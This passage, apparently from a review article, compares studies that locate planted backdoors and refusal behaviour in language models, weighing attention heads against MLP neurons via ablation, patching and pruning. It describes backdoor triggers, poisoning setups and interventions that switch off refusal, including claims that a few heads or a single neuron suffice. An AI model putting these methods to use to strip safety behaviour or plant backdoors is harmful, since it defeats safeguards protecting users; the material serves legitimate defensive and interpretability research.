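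Lelle concludes that the attention values play no causal part, which seems too strong because replacing them stopped eight of the 22 successes. The comparison also favours the MLPs, because the output of W_down is everything the MLP adds to the residual stream, while the values are only an intermediate step in attention. Lelle did not run the matching test, which would patch the output of W_O. The experiment covers just one clean and one poisoned adapter.

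### Removing a backdoor neuron by neuron

Unlike these two studies, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines single neurons, using a defence called Decnip. A defender seldom knows the trigger, so Decnip first searches for short strings with the same effect. For each neuron, it then compares the average activation on harmful requests containing such a string (A_trig) with the average on ordinary prompts (A_norm), which are harmless requests and harmful ones without the string.

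A neuron qualifies in either of two ways:

- *Over-activation.* Both averages are positive, A_trig − A_norm > η, and (A_trig − A_norm) / A_norm > λ.
- *Sign change.* One average is positive and the other negative, and they differ by more than η.

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, the values for Llama-2-7B, a neuron that goes from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one that goes from 8 to 9.5 does not, because it rises by only 19%. A neuron that goes from −0.4 to 0.9 qualifies by changing sign. A neuron that goes from −2 to −3.5 can never qualify. This is hard to justify, because reversing the signs of a neuron's weights in both W_up and W_down leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but can change whether the rule selects that neuron.

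Decnip treats each output dimension of the three MLP matrices as a generalised neuron and does not cover attention. It selected between 0.04% and 0.13% of these neurons, then multiplied their weights by a small factor instead of deleting them.

Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9% (a little over 3% when averaged across the separate attacks). In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Capabilities declined modestly. Average scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell from 6.38 to 6.19 for Llama-2-7B and from 8.23 to 7.41 for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop. On the programming test HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.0% to 47.6%.

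Full removal would have cost much more. When Li, Han and colleagues moved the factor towards zero, the attack success rate stayed low but the models' scores on programming and conversation collapsed. So even a set of about one neuron in a thousand does other work that the model can't do without. (The exact factor behind the main results is unclear, since the text gives 0.1 and the list of settings gives 0.01.)

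They also tested PURE, an existing defence that prunes heads. It left an average attack success rate of 31.8% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score from 49.0% to 0.6%. Decnip, which targets neurons, did better, but the difference may come from the choice of unit, the method of selecting units or Decnip's access to strings that set off the backdoor. PURE was designed for models like BERT and chooses heads without using a trigger.

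### Can both be right?

One explanation that would reconcile these results is that heads carry the trigger's signal to the place where the model produces its answer, and MLPs turn that signal into the planted response. Disabling either the heads or the MLPs would then stop the backdoor. The studies differ in how well they test this explanation, because they varied almost everything at once.

| Study | Largest model in the experiments on location | Trigger | How the backdoor got in | What the intervention changed |
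|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhou and colleagues | 7 billion | word, phrase, sentences | LoRA | a head's whole output |
| Lin and colleagues | 7 billion | word, phrase | fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | where a head looks |
| Jin and colleagues | 7 billion | words, phrases, sentence structure | poisoned training data | where a head looks, by retraining |
| Lamparth and Reuel | 355 million | word, phrase | fine-tuning | a whole MLP or attention stage |
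| Lelle | 1.5 billion | phrase | LoRA | the difference between a poisoned and a clean adapter |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 70 billion | word, phrase | fine-tuning, direct editing of weights | most of a neuron's output |

The last column probably explains much of the apparent conflict. Setting a head to zero removes everything it carries, including what it carried before the poisoning, while Lelle's patching removes only what differs between the two adapters.

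Suppose a head in the clean model already copies unusual phrases to the end of the prompt, and poisoning trains an MLP to respond to one of them. Ablating the head would stop the backdoor. Replacing the head's values with those from the clean model would have no effect, because the clean values contain the same phrase. Ablation would therefore locate the backdoor in the head, while replacement with clean values would locate it in the MLP.

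The frozen toy models fit this account well, since they learned their strongest backdoors while the heads kept their old weights. The weaker effect of the attention values in Lelle's experiment also fits. The backdoor vector does too. Adding it worked best in early layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, so the heads supply a signal that later layers still have to turn into a response. But those later layers contain heads as well as MLPs, so the result doesn't show that the MLPs convert the signal.

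Other findings suggest that the order is less simple. The MLPs that mattered in GPT-2 Medium were in the first quarter of the model, which is early for producing a response, so they may have recognised the three-word trigger at its own position before any head passed the signal on. In Yao and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement, neurons likewise act both before and after the head. The MLPs in Lelle's experiment, at layers 17 to 21 of 28, could belong to the last stage. The top-scoring head for Llama's fixed-output backdoor is so close to the end of the model that it may itself write part of the refusal.

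Trigger type probably affects how well a search over heads works. Heads can attend to a trigger word at one position, whereas an unusual sentence structure is spread over the whole text. Jin and colleagues found that PURE left BERT with an attack success rate of 17% for a word trigger and 35% for a structural one on the same task. The results in *Backdoor Attribution* don't isolate the effect of trigger type, because each trigger is paired with a different planted behaviour. The fixed-output backdoor was the hardest to remove in both models, but either its trigger or its response could be the reason.

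Where a search finds a backdoor can also depend on how the backdoor was inserted. Two of the four attacks in the Decnip experiments, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, write the backdoor directly into MLP weights, so a search should find it there. Decnip did about as well on the other two attacks, which use fine-tuning, so direct edits to MLP weights don't account for its success.

How well removing heads works seems to depend on the model. For jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2-7B, removing 32 heads lowered the attack success rate from 75.8% to 3.5%, and Decnip lowered it from 87.1% to 1.8% for one planted by fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the same number of heads lowered it only from 78.9% to 54.3%, while Decnip lowered it from 82.9% to 1.0%. The triggers and judges differed, so this is a rough comparison. Yu, Zhou and colleagues suspect that removing heads works less well in Qwen because its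 heads share keys and values, which might spread the signal more widely. If that is right, heads could be a poor target in most recent models, whose heads also share keys and values.

Model size may also matter, but there is little evidence. In Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, Lelle could no longer reliably tell poisoned adapters from clean ones by the magnitude of their additions to the model, because random differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison. Nobody has repeated the patching experiment at that size.

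A direct test of the explanation would follow the signal from the heads to the MLPs within one model. As a next step, Lelle proposes path patching, which would insert the heads' triggered outputs into a clean run but pass them only to the MLPs. If the planted response appeared, the MLPs would be converting the signal into that response. If it appeared only when later heads also received the signal, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. SafeSeek's mixed search removed heads and neurons from the same backdoored model, but it can't test this because its masks don't record which units feed which.

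## Where refusal has been found: heads and neurons

Findings about refusal vary even more than those about backdoors. Some researchers report that refusal depends on one or a few attention heads, while others trace it to thousands of neurons. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because an attention head is much larger than a neuron and the experiments test different things.

### From one head to fifty

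Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, measured how much ablating one head changes a model's reaction to a harmful request. Their score, Ships, is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the head. A second version covers a whole set of requests and measures how far the ablation shifts the main directions of the model's internal vectors. Their search method, Sahara, extends this second version to small groups of heads, usually no more than five.

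Neither version measures refusal directly. Yu and colleagues describe Ships as the fall in the probability of a refusal, but KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, not in which direction. Zhou and colleagues reason that a safety-trained model refuses almost every harmful request, so any change is probably towards compliance. This is plausible for Llama-2-7B-chat, which complied with only 4% of the requests before ablation, but less so for Vicuna-7B, which complied with 27%. The ablated models' responses are therefore better evidence than the scores.

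For each request, Zhou and colleagues ablated the model's highest-scoring attention head. This raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama, which has 1,024 heads, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna. In Llama, ablating the same head for every request did about as much, adding 58 and 63 percentage points on two sets of requests. Ablating most other heads individually had a negligible effect. When several heads were ablated together, the effect peaked at three heads and then declined, because the model began to write nonsense, which the judge counted as a failed attack.

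These figures come from a bare question-and-answer format. With Llama's official chat format, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests and the ablated one answered a little over 30%. So part of the model's refusal behavior seems to come from the chat format and doesn't depend on that head.

The kind of ablation matters more. The large effects came from flattening a head's attention, as Lin and colleagues did with backdoors. Shrinking a head's whole output to almost nothing barely changed Llama's refusals, adding 0 to 2 points on average across the same two sets. The contrast was weaker in Vicuna. The two kinds of ablation also identified mostly different heads as the ten most important. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) likewise found that zeroing up to 20 top-ranked heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models, though they ranked heads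 by attention to the system prompt.

Llama therefore probably doesn't need these heads in the ordinary sense. A head with flattened attention still adds output to the residual stream, and that output may cause later layers to process the request as harmless. If the head adds nothing, other parts of the model may compensate. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which scales down heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, describes this kind of self-repair as a limit on ablation.

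Zhou and colleagues used five short tests of reading, common sense and school science to measure how much capability the model lost when attention was flattened. They report little loss, and the model usually scored higher than versions compressed by two standard pruning methods. That comparison is lenient, though, because pruning changes weights throughout a model. None of the five tests covers mathematics or longer writing.

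*ASGuard* (2025) re-implemented Sahara and found that it picked out heads that matter for refusal in general more often than heads that matter only when an attacker rewords requests in one particular way. A small group of heads may therefore explain how a model refuses plainly worded requests, but only part of how it handles disguised ones.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, also conclude that refusal is concentrated in too few heads, though they find a larger number of them. They ranked heads by how much each one writes along the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal vector on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Earlier work had found that removing this direction suppresses refusal and adding it causes refusal.

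In four Llama and Qwen chat models, ablating more of the top heads made harmful responses much more common. In the worked example, ablating 50 heads, or 5% of the total, led Llama-3-8B to answer a request it had refused. The ablated models were not benchmarked, but some results suggest wider damage. With about 200 heads ablated, responses became very short or incoherent. In one Qwen model, the share of replies claiming not to understand the request rose from 0% at 50 heads to 46% at 200.

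Huang and colleagues find the heads in the middle and upper layers, and note that Zhou's group, using Sahara, had found them mainly in early layers. Huang's ranking may explain some of this difference, because it favours heads that write along one direction, and a head that detects signs of harm earlier on need not write along that direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work in which many directions can control refusal, and recognising harm and refusing are separable mechanisms. Huang's ranking also ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

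### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues regard the concentration of refusal in a few heads as a weakness that training can fix. They switch off a random half of the heads in every layer while the model learns to refuse. No fixed group of heads is always available, so the model has to learn to refuse with many different groups.

They fine-tuned the four models this way on 256 harmful requests. They mixed in ordinary requests, for which all heads stayed on, and used the models' own earlier responses as the targets. Afterwards, harmful responses increased much more slowly as they ablated more heads. They also ran four automated jailbreak methods, which search for wordings that avoid refusal. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after the training.

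| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models lost little capability. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on a science test, and GSM8K scores fell by at most 1.6 points. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 2 points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

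These are large improvements, but the table compares the trained models only with the originals, not with models given the same extra training with all their heads on. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from switching heads off and how much from the extra training in refusal. The slower decline under ablation is better evidence that refusal spread.

If so, the number of heads behind refusal depends partly on training. Two models with the same architecture could refuse the same requests, one through a few heads and the other through many. A removal test would find a small set of heads in the first model but no such set in the second, even though the second model's heads also contribute to refusal.

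### Copying neurons from a safer model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for what safety training changes. They trained three base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then trained a copy of each resulting model further on pairs of responses, with the less harmful response marked as better.

They gave both versions the same text and compared every MLP neuron. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two versions:

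score = √(average over tokens of (a_safer − a_less safe)²).

A high score doesn't show that a neuron has any effect on safety, so they tested the top neurons by copying:

1. Run the safer version on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the less safe version on the same text, with the stored values in place of its own.
3. Add the token it predicts to the text, and repeat until the response is complete.

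A separate model rated the responses, giving safer ones lower scores. On the BeaverTails set of harmful prompts, the less safe Llama 2 version scored −2.4 and the safer one −11.8. Copying 20,000 neurons into the less safe version lowered its score to −12.0. Copying 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

Chen and colleagues say that 20,000 neurons recover over 90% of the safer version's safety performance. It is more informative to ask how much of the gain from safety training they recover, and their scores give this on four sets of prompts:

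| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The claim holds by this measure in three of twelve cases. The neurons still recover at least two thirds of the gain in every case, including on prompts that Chen and colleagues did not use to find them.

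The 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The percentage is lowest in Gemma because the researchers copied the same number in all three models and Gemma has more neurons, so it doesn't show that refusal is more concentrated there. Safety improved gradually as they copied more neurons, so 20,000 is not a natural boundary. The version of the paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, puts the share at about 5%.

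Chen and colleagues could not have found attention heads in this experiment because they searched only the MLPs. Their training also adjusted only the MLPs, by learning a multiplier for each activation. They acknowledge that developers often train all of a model's weights and that they don't know how this would affect the neurons.

The only measure of general ability was perplexity on Wikipedia text. Copying neurons into the less safe version raised perplexity by at most 0.1, and copying them into the original base model raised it by 0.2 to 0.5. These increases show how much ability a model loses when it is made safer this way. The loss from removing these neurons was not measured and could be large, since about 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness.

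### Neurons in attention as well as MLPs

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched both attention and MLP layers. They define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, which is close to a generalised neuron. They kept the neurons whose ablation noticeably changed the model's internal values on every one of a set of harmful requests. They then ablated these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random neurons. All figures in the table are percentages.

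| Model | ASR, intact | ASR, random neurons ablated | ASR, selected neurons ablated | MMLU, intact → selected ablated | GSM8K, intact → selected ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 48.2 → 47.8 | 24.8 → 21.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 65.3 → 62.7 | 75.9 → 72.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 59.2 → 58.5 | 43.6 → 42.1 |

This is the clearest removal test among the experiments described so far. The judge only searched for certain phrases, but gibberish can't explain the result, since the ablated Llama-3 still solved 72% of the GSM8K problems. Little of the capability loss is specific to these neurons, because ablating them never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points beyond the drop from random ablation.

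Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the neurons serve only safety. Their selection rule doesn't establish this, because a neuron that matters for every text, harmful or not, would pass it too. Two benchmarks also can't rule out losses in other abilities. The paper gives the size of the set as about 0.5% of all parameters in one place and 0.1% in another.

Zhao and colleagues found that 77% of the neurons they selected in Llama-2 were in attention, although attention has fewer than half as many weights as the MLPs. Eswar and colleagues' audit of selectors found the opposite for Llama-3.1. One reason for caution about the 77% is that Zhao and colleagues measured importance differently in the two places. They estimated how much the attention weights changed for attention, and how much the output vector changed for MLPs. These quantities have no common scale, so the split depends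 partly on the threshold set for each. Setting the penalties for heads and neurons in a mixed search involves the same difficulty.

Their results by layer are more informative. Ablating the selected neurons in only the first ten layers of Llama-2 almost eliminated refusal. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, refusal broke down only after they had ablated nearly all the selected neurons. This fits the early heads that Zhou and colleagues found better than the later ones that Huang and colleagues found.

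Zhao and colleagues also strengthened refusal by training only the selected neurons on 50 examples of refusals. Averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 2.0%, with no loss on MMLU, GSM8K or a science test. The same training lowered the rate to 5–14% in three base models that had complied with almost everything. Training the selected neurons can therefore produce refusals. However, the main results compare the method with another defence and not with training the same number of random neurons, so training other neurons might work just as well.

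### Safety neurons across languages

Models often refuse less reliably in languages with little safety data. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for any two of five languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, which may explain the difference. They concluded that safety doesn't transfer between languages.

Later work suggests that the neurons several languages share still matter. *Who Transfers Safety?*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that suppressing these neurons reduced safety in many of those languages at once, while strengthening them made refusals more consistent. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) multiplied the activations of English safety neurons by a constant and saw fewer harmful responses in other languages too. They chose MLP neurons whose activations differed strongly and reliably between harmful and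 harmless requests.

The improvement varied by language. Widely used languages shared more safety neurons with English, and less common ones shared fewer. Liang and colleagues suggest that amplification fails when a language relies on other neurons, because it strengthens the wrong pattern. They therefore edit the weights that feed the safety neurons, so that a harmful request in the weaker language produces the activations its English version would. The edit ΔW minimises

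‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

Here X_low holds the model's internal vectors for harmful requests in the weaker language, and D is the gap between the safety neurons' current values and the English ones. The first term closes that gap. The second penalises any change in how the neurons respond to harmless requests, whose vectors are in X_safe. The third keeps the edit small, and γ and λ set the balance between the terms. The method also restricts ΔW to a few independent directions because there are few examples to fit. The solution takes one direct calculation and no training.

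In tests on eight languages with Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, attack success rates reportedly fell sharply, with a negligible effect on general reasoning. The second term protects general ability only on the kinds of harmless requests it includes, much as SafeSeek's clean loss protects only what its training prompts require.

### How a few heads and thousands of neurons can both be right

Part of the gap comes from counting units of different sizes. In Llama-2-7B, whose heads don't share keys and values, a head has about 2.1 million weights, as many as 171 MLP neurons. Zhou and colleagues' three heads have as many weights as 512 neurons. Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons outnumber those heads by more than 6,000 to one, but have only 39 times as many weights. Fifty heads in Llama-3-8B, the number in Huang and colleagues' example, have the same number of weights as about 5,350 neurons, if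 each head's total includes a quarter of the key and value weights it shares.

Zhou and colleagues' own comparison makes the gap look wider, at 0.018% of the model's parameters for three heads against about 5% for Chen and colleagues' neurons. The first figure appears to count only the one matrix they altered in each head, out of four. The second is a share of the MLP neurons, not of all parameters. Counting all the weights in the heads and in the neurons gives about 0.09% and 3.6% of the model's parameters.

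The rest of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Ablation shows whether a working model depends on a unit, while copying activations shows whether a set of units can restore the behaviour in a model that lacks it. Restoring the behaviour usually takes more units. Suppose one head carries the signal "this request is harmful" to the end of the prompt, where 1,000 neurons respond to it. Each neuron adds one point towards refusing, and the model refuses at 900 points.

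- Ablating the head stops refusal, because none of the neurons receives the signal.
- Ablating any 101 of the neurons also stops it, because the total falls to 899.
- Restoring refusal in a model whose neurons don't respond to the signal takes 900 copied neurons.

The mechanism is the same each time, but the answers are 1, 101 and 900. Real results show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues needed about 0.5% of neurons to remove refusal, while Chen and colleagues copied about 5% to restore most of the gain, though the two groups define neurons differently. Zhou and colleagues list an attack success rate of 64% for modifying the neurons that Chen and colleagues' method selects in Llama-2, and 72% for their own three heads. But Chen and colleagues chose the size of that set for copying, and a much smaller set might have been enough to remove refusal. Removing refusal does not require thousands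 of neurons. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that intervening on a single MLP neuron was enough to switch off refusal in seven models. This lowered average scores by 0.6 to 8.8 points on MMLU and 0.1 to 1.2 on GSM8K, depending on the form of the intervention.

There is also some evidence for the division of labour in the example. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety-trained Llama's attention weights with the base model's, the model stayed almost as safe. So the base model's heads could already supply what is needed for refusal, and safety training must have changed how other parts, mainly the MLPs, use it. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues produced safer models by adjusting MLPs alone. Similarly, Lamparth and Reuel's toy backdoors worked best when the heads kept their old weights.

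As with backdoors, comparing a model before and after training would then reveal the parts that changed, here neurons, while ablation could also reveal heads that training left unchanged. But none of these studies traced the signal from particular heads to particular neurons. The evidence for Zhou and colleagues' heads comes only from ablation, and only from the kind that flattens their attention. Nobody has shown that copying these heads' outputs into a less safe model would make it refuse.

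## The same behaviour located with three kinds of unit

The studies of backdoors and refusal described so far differ in their models, triggers and tests as well as in their units. A better comparison would change only the unit. Yu and colleagues come closest to this. They used SafeSeek, their mask-learning method, to search one Llama model for the same backdoor three times: over neurons, over heads, and over both together. They then did the same for refusal.

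### Models, triggers and measures

Yu and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They planted three backdoors, one at a time, by training LoRA add-ons on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned:

- *Refusal.* A made-up, Latin-sounding phrase at the start of a prompt makes the model refuse a harmless request.
- *Jailbreak.* The letters "cf" at a random position make the model comply with a harmful request.
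- *Mislabel.* A news text rewritten as poetry makes the model put it in the wrong category.

They tested each backdoor on the dataset they had used to plant it (in-domain) and on a different one (out-of-domain). For the refusal backdoor, these were Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For the model's own refusal of harmful requests, they used a general set of such requests and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. They used the classifier Llama Guard to label each response as harmful or not.

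They also measured ROUGE, the word overlap between a response and a reference answer, because a model with an ASR of zero may still give useless answers. They tested general ability on GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag, with five worked examples in each prompt.

### Removing a backdoor

These are the results for the refusal backdoor in Llama. All figures are percentages, and paired figures are in-domain and out-of-domain.

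| Units removed | Share removed | ASR | ROUGE with trigger | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before poisoning | – | 0.0 / 0.0 | 50.1 / 44.9 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| None, after poisoning | – | 100.0 / 100.0 | 2.9 / 3.5 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 56.6 |
| Neurons | 0.42 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 52.7 / 45.5 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 57.0 |
| Heads | 3.61 | 6.6 / 14.4 | 63.4 / 48.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
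| Heads and neurons | 1.37 of heads, 0.59 of neurons | 0.8 / 1.6 | 74.6 / 60.3 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 54.3 |

Removing the heads weakened the backdoor a great deal, but less than removing the units found by the other two searches. The attack success rates all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 256. If 256 prompts were tested, the backdoor still worked on 17 and 37 of them after the head search, on two and four after the mixed search, and on none and one after the neuron search. The difference between the mixed and neuron searches is too small to mean much.

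Removing the mixed set restored the model's answers best by ROUGE, but a higher score isn't necessarily better here. Even before poisoning, the model scored only 50.1% and 44.9% on prompts with the trigger phrase. It scored 100% on ordinary TruthfulQA prompts, so the references there are probably its own answers, and the strange phrase presumably changes how it words them. Removing the neurons therefore returned the model to roughly its original scores. Removing the mixed set made the phrase affect its answers less than it did before poisoning, which SafeSeek's training rewards.

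The mixed set also produced the largest drop on GSM8K, 7.4 points. Yu and colleagues give error margins for the neuron search but not for the other two. The margin on GSM8K is 1.9 points for the backdoored model and 4.5 for the model without the selected neurons. One would expect margins of that size from about 500 and 100 questions, respectively. If they tested the mixed set on 500 questions, its drop relative to the backdoored model is probably real, but the seven-point gap between the mixed set and the neuron set could easily be due to chance. The differences on HellaSwag are all within the margin of error, and those on MMLU are small.

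### Removing refusal

In this table, a higher attack success rate means that the search removed refusal more completely.

| Units removed | Share removed (%) | ASR (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8 / 7.9 | 72.5 or 70.5 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Neurons | 0.32 | 96.1 / 96.6 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Heads | 8.89 | 60.2 / 60.0 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 51.0 |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03 of heads, 0.79 of neurons | 96.9 / 81.5 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 52.9 |

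Neurons alone did as well as the mixture on the in-domain requests and on MMLU, and better on AgentHarm. Heads did worst on both the harmful requests and MMLU. After the head search removed 91 of the 1,024 heads, the model still resisted about 40% of the harmful requests and scored 10.4 points lower on MMLU. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its score above chance, compared with about an eighth for each of the other two sets.

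The GSM8K baseline is uncertain. Yu and colleagues give 72.5 for the intact model in one table, but the losses they list for these three searches imply 70.5. The choice of baseline changes each loss by two points but not the order of the three, though the scores are too close together to rank the units.

Removing refusal lowered the MMLU score more than removing the backdoor did, even though it involved fewer neurons. The score fell by 5.5 points when the 0.32% of neurons located for refusal were removed, compared with 1.6 points for the 0.42% located for the backdoor. This may be because a short round of fine-tuning added the backdoor to a finished model, while refusal developed over much longer training and shares more units with other abilities.

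### What else changed between the searches

"Neuron" in SafeSeek means a generalised neuron, so the neuron search could also switch off single outputs of the attention matrices. The three searches therefore differed in which parts of the model they could reach, as well as in the size of their units:

| Search | What it could remove in attention | What it could remove in the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | single matrix outputs | single matrix outputs |
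| Heads | whole heads | nothing |
| Heads and neurons | whole heads | single matrix outputs |

The mixed search adds the MLPs to the head search. This lowered the out-of-domain ASR for the backdoor from 14.4% to 1.6% and raised the in-domain ASR for refusal from 60.2% to 96.9%. The neuron search then divides attention into smaller units, which changed the in-domain rates by less than one point. The head search may therefore have done badly mainly because it excluded the MLPs, and much less because heads are large units. Yu and colleagues don't report the two searches needed to separate these explanations, one over single attention outputs that leaves the MLPs alone and one over MLP neurons that leaves attention alone.

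The training objectives and hand-set penalties also differed between searches. The head searches for both refusal and the backdoor had no loss on the isolated circuit's output. The head search for refusal also put extra weight on producing harmful content. That should have helped it remove refusal, which makes the 60% result look worse, but it may also have increased the damage elsewhere.

The percentages exaggerate the differences in size. The following estimates assume that SafeSeek counts every output of every matrix in a layer as a neuron, and that each neuron has 4,096 weights, the smaller of its two possible sizes. The totals that include neurons are therefore minimums.

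| Search | Removed for the backdoor | Removed for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 5,780 neurons (24 million weights) | 4,400 neurons (18 million) |
| Heads | 37 heads (39 million) | 91 heads (95 million) |
| Heads and neurons | 14 heads, 6,190 neurons (40 million) | 31 heads, 8,280 neurons (66 million) |

For the backdoor, the percentage of heads in the head set is nearly nine times the percentage of neurons in the neuron set, but the head set contains at most 1.6 times as many weights. The mixed set contains 14 heads and more neurons than the neuron set. The drop in GSM8K performance with the mixed set may simply come from removing more of the model.

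Yu and colleagues don't report repeating their search with different random seeds. Their error margins match the sampling error expected from the number of benchmark questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary from one search to the next.

### Other triggers and Qwen

Yu and colleagues compared the three kinds of unit on only one backdoor. For the other five combinations of backdoor and model, they report the neuron search alone. The table gives percentages before and after removal.

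| Model and backdoor | Share removed | ASR, in-domain | ASR, out-of-domain | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.4 | 72.5 → 72.0 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 72.6 → 70.9 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama, mislabel | 0.14 | 100.0 → 15.2 | 100.0 → 30.1 | 73.8 → 73.3 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 80.3 → 86.3 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
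| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 86.1 → 82.8 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen, mislabel | 0.08 | 100.0 → 10.9 | 100.0 → 6.6 | 88.9 → 86.5 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Yu and colleagues lead with the refusal backdoor in Llama, the cleanest of the six. The poetry trigger was the hardest to remove in Llama, where it still worked on 30% of out-of-domain texts afterwards. This could be due to either the diffuse trigger or the planted response. In Qwen, planting the refusal backdoor had lowered GSM8K accuracy from 90.0% to 80.3%, and removing 0.18% of the neurons recovered about six of the lost points, so some of those neurons had apparently been interfering with ordinary arithmetic.

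The mixed search also removed refusal from Qwen. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 99.2% in-domain and from 6.3% to 94.2% on AgentHarm, while MMLU fell only from 77.1% to 74.9%.

Isolation tests gave larger sets of neurons than removal tests for all six backdoors. The isolated circuits contained between 1.2% and 8.9% of the neurons and produced the planted behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts. For the jailbreak backdoor, the complete models did so on only 90.6% of triggered prompts in Llama and 85.6% in Qwen, so the circuits don't reproduce the poisoned model's behaviour exactly.

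The isolation test for refusal is harder to interpret. In Llama, Yu and colleagues kept 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and the attack success rate was 0.0% on both sets of requests. They take this as nearly perfect refusal. But a model that has lost over 98% of its neurons may write gibberish, which Llama Guard would probably not classify as harmful. The share of responses that refuse the request would be better evidence.

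If the result holds, about three heads are enough to produce refusal, while the removal set contained 31. The difference could arise if refusal, like the invented backdoor, has more than one route.

### Training only the located units

A developer can also retrain the located units instead of removing them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only the backdoor circuit on clean data, leaving about 98% of Llama's parameters and 94% of Qwen's unchanged. The attack success rate fell to zero in both models. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning also reduced it to zero, and the two methods gave nearly equal GSM8K scores (68.8% against 68.4% in Llama and 82.3% against 81.8% in Qwen).

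They say their method has the advantage of training far fewer parameters, but this is doubtful because LoRA trains only small add-ons. If the comparison run used add-ons on every matrix, of the same size as those that planted the backdoor, it trained about 42 million parameters in Llama, while 2% of the model is about 160 million. Retraining is also not clearly better than ablation. In both models, removing neurons left higher GSM8K scores (72.0% in Llama and 86.3% in Qwen) than retraining did, although in Qwen it also left a little of the backdoor.

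Yu and colleagues also used the refusal circuit to keep a model safe while training it to be more helpful. The abstract describes leaving the circuit out of this training, while the method section describes training only the circuit, so it isn't clear which parameters changed. In Llama, the share of harmless responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 94.5% to 93.8% with their method and to 89.8% with LoRA. In Qwen, it fell from 100% to 99.2% with their method and to 97.6% with LoRA. These advantages are modest, and they don't compare their method with training restricted to an equal number of random units, which might also protect refusal simply by changing less of the model.

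### A comparison that includes MLP neurons alone

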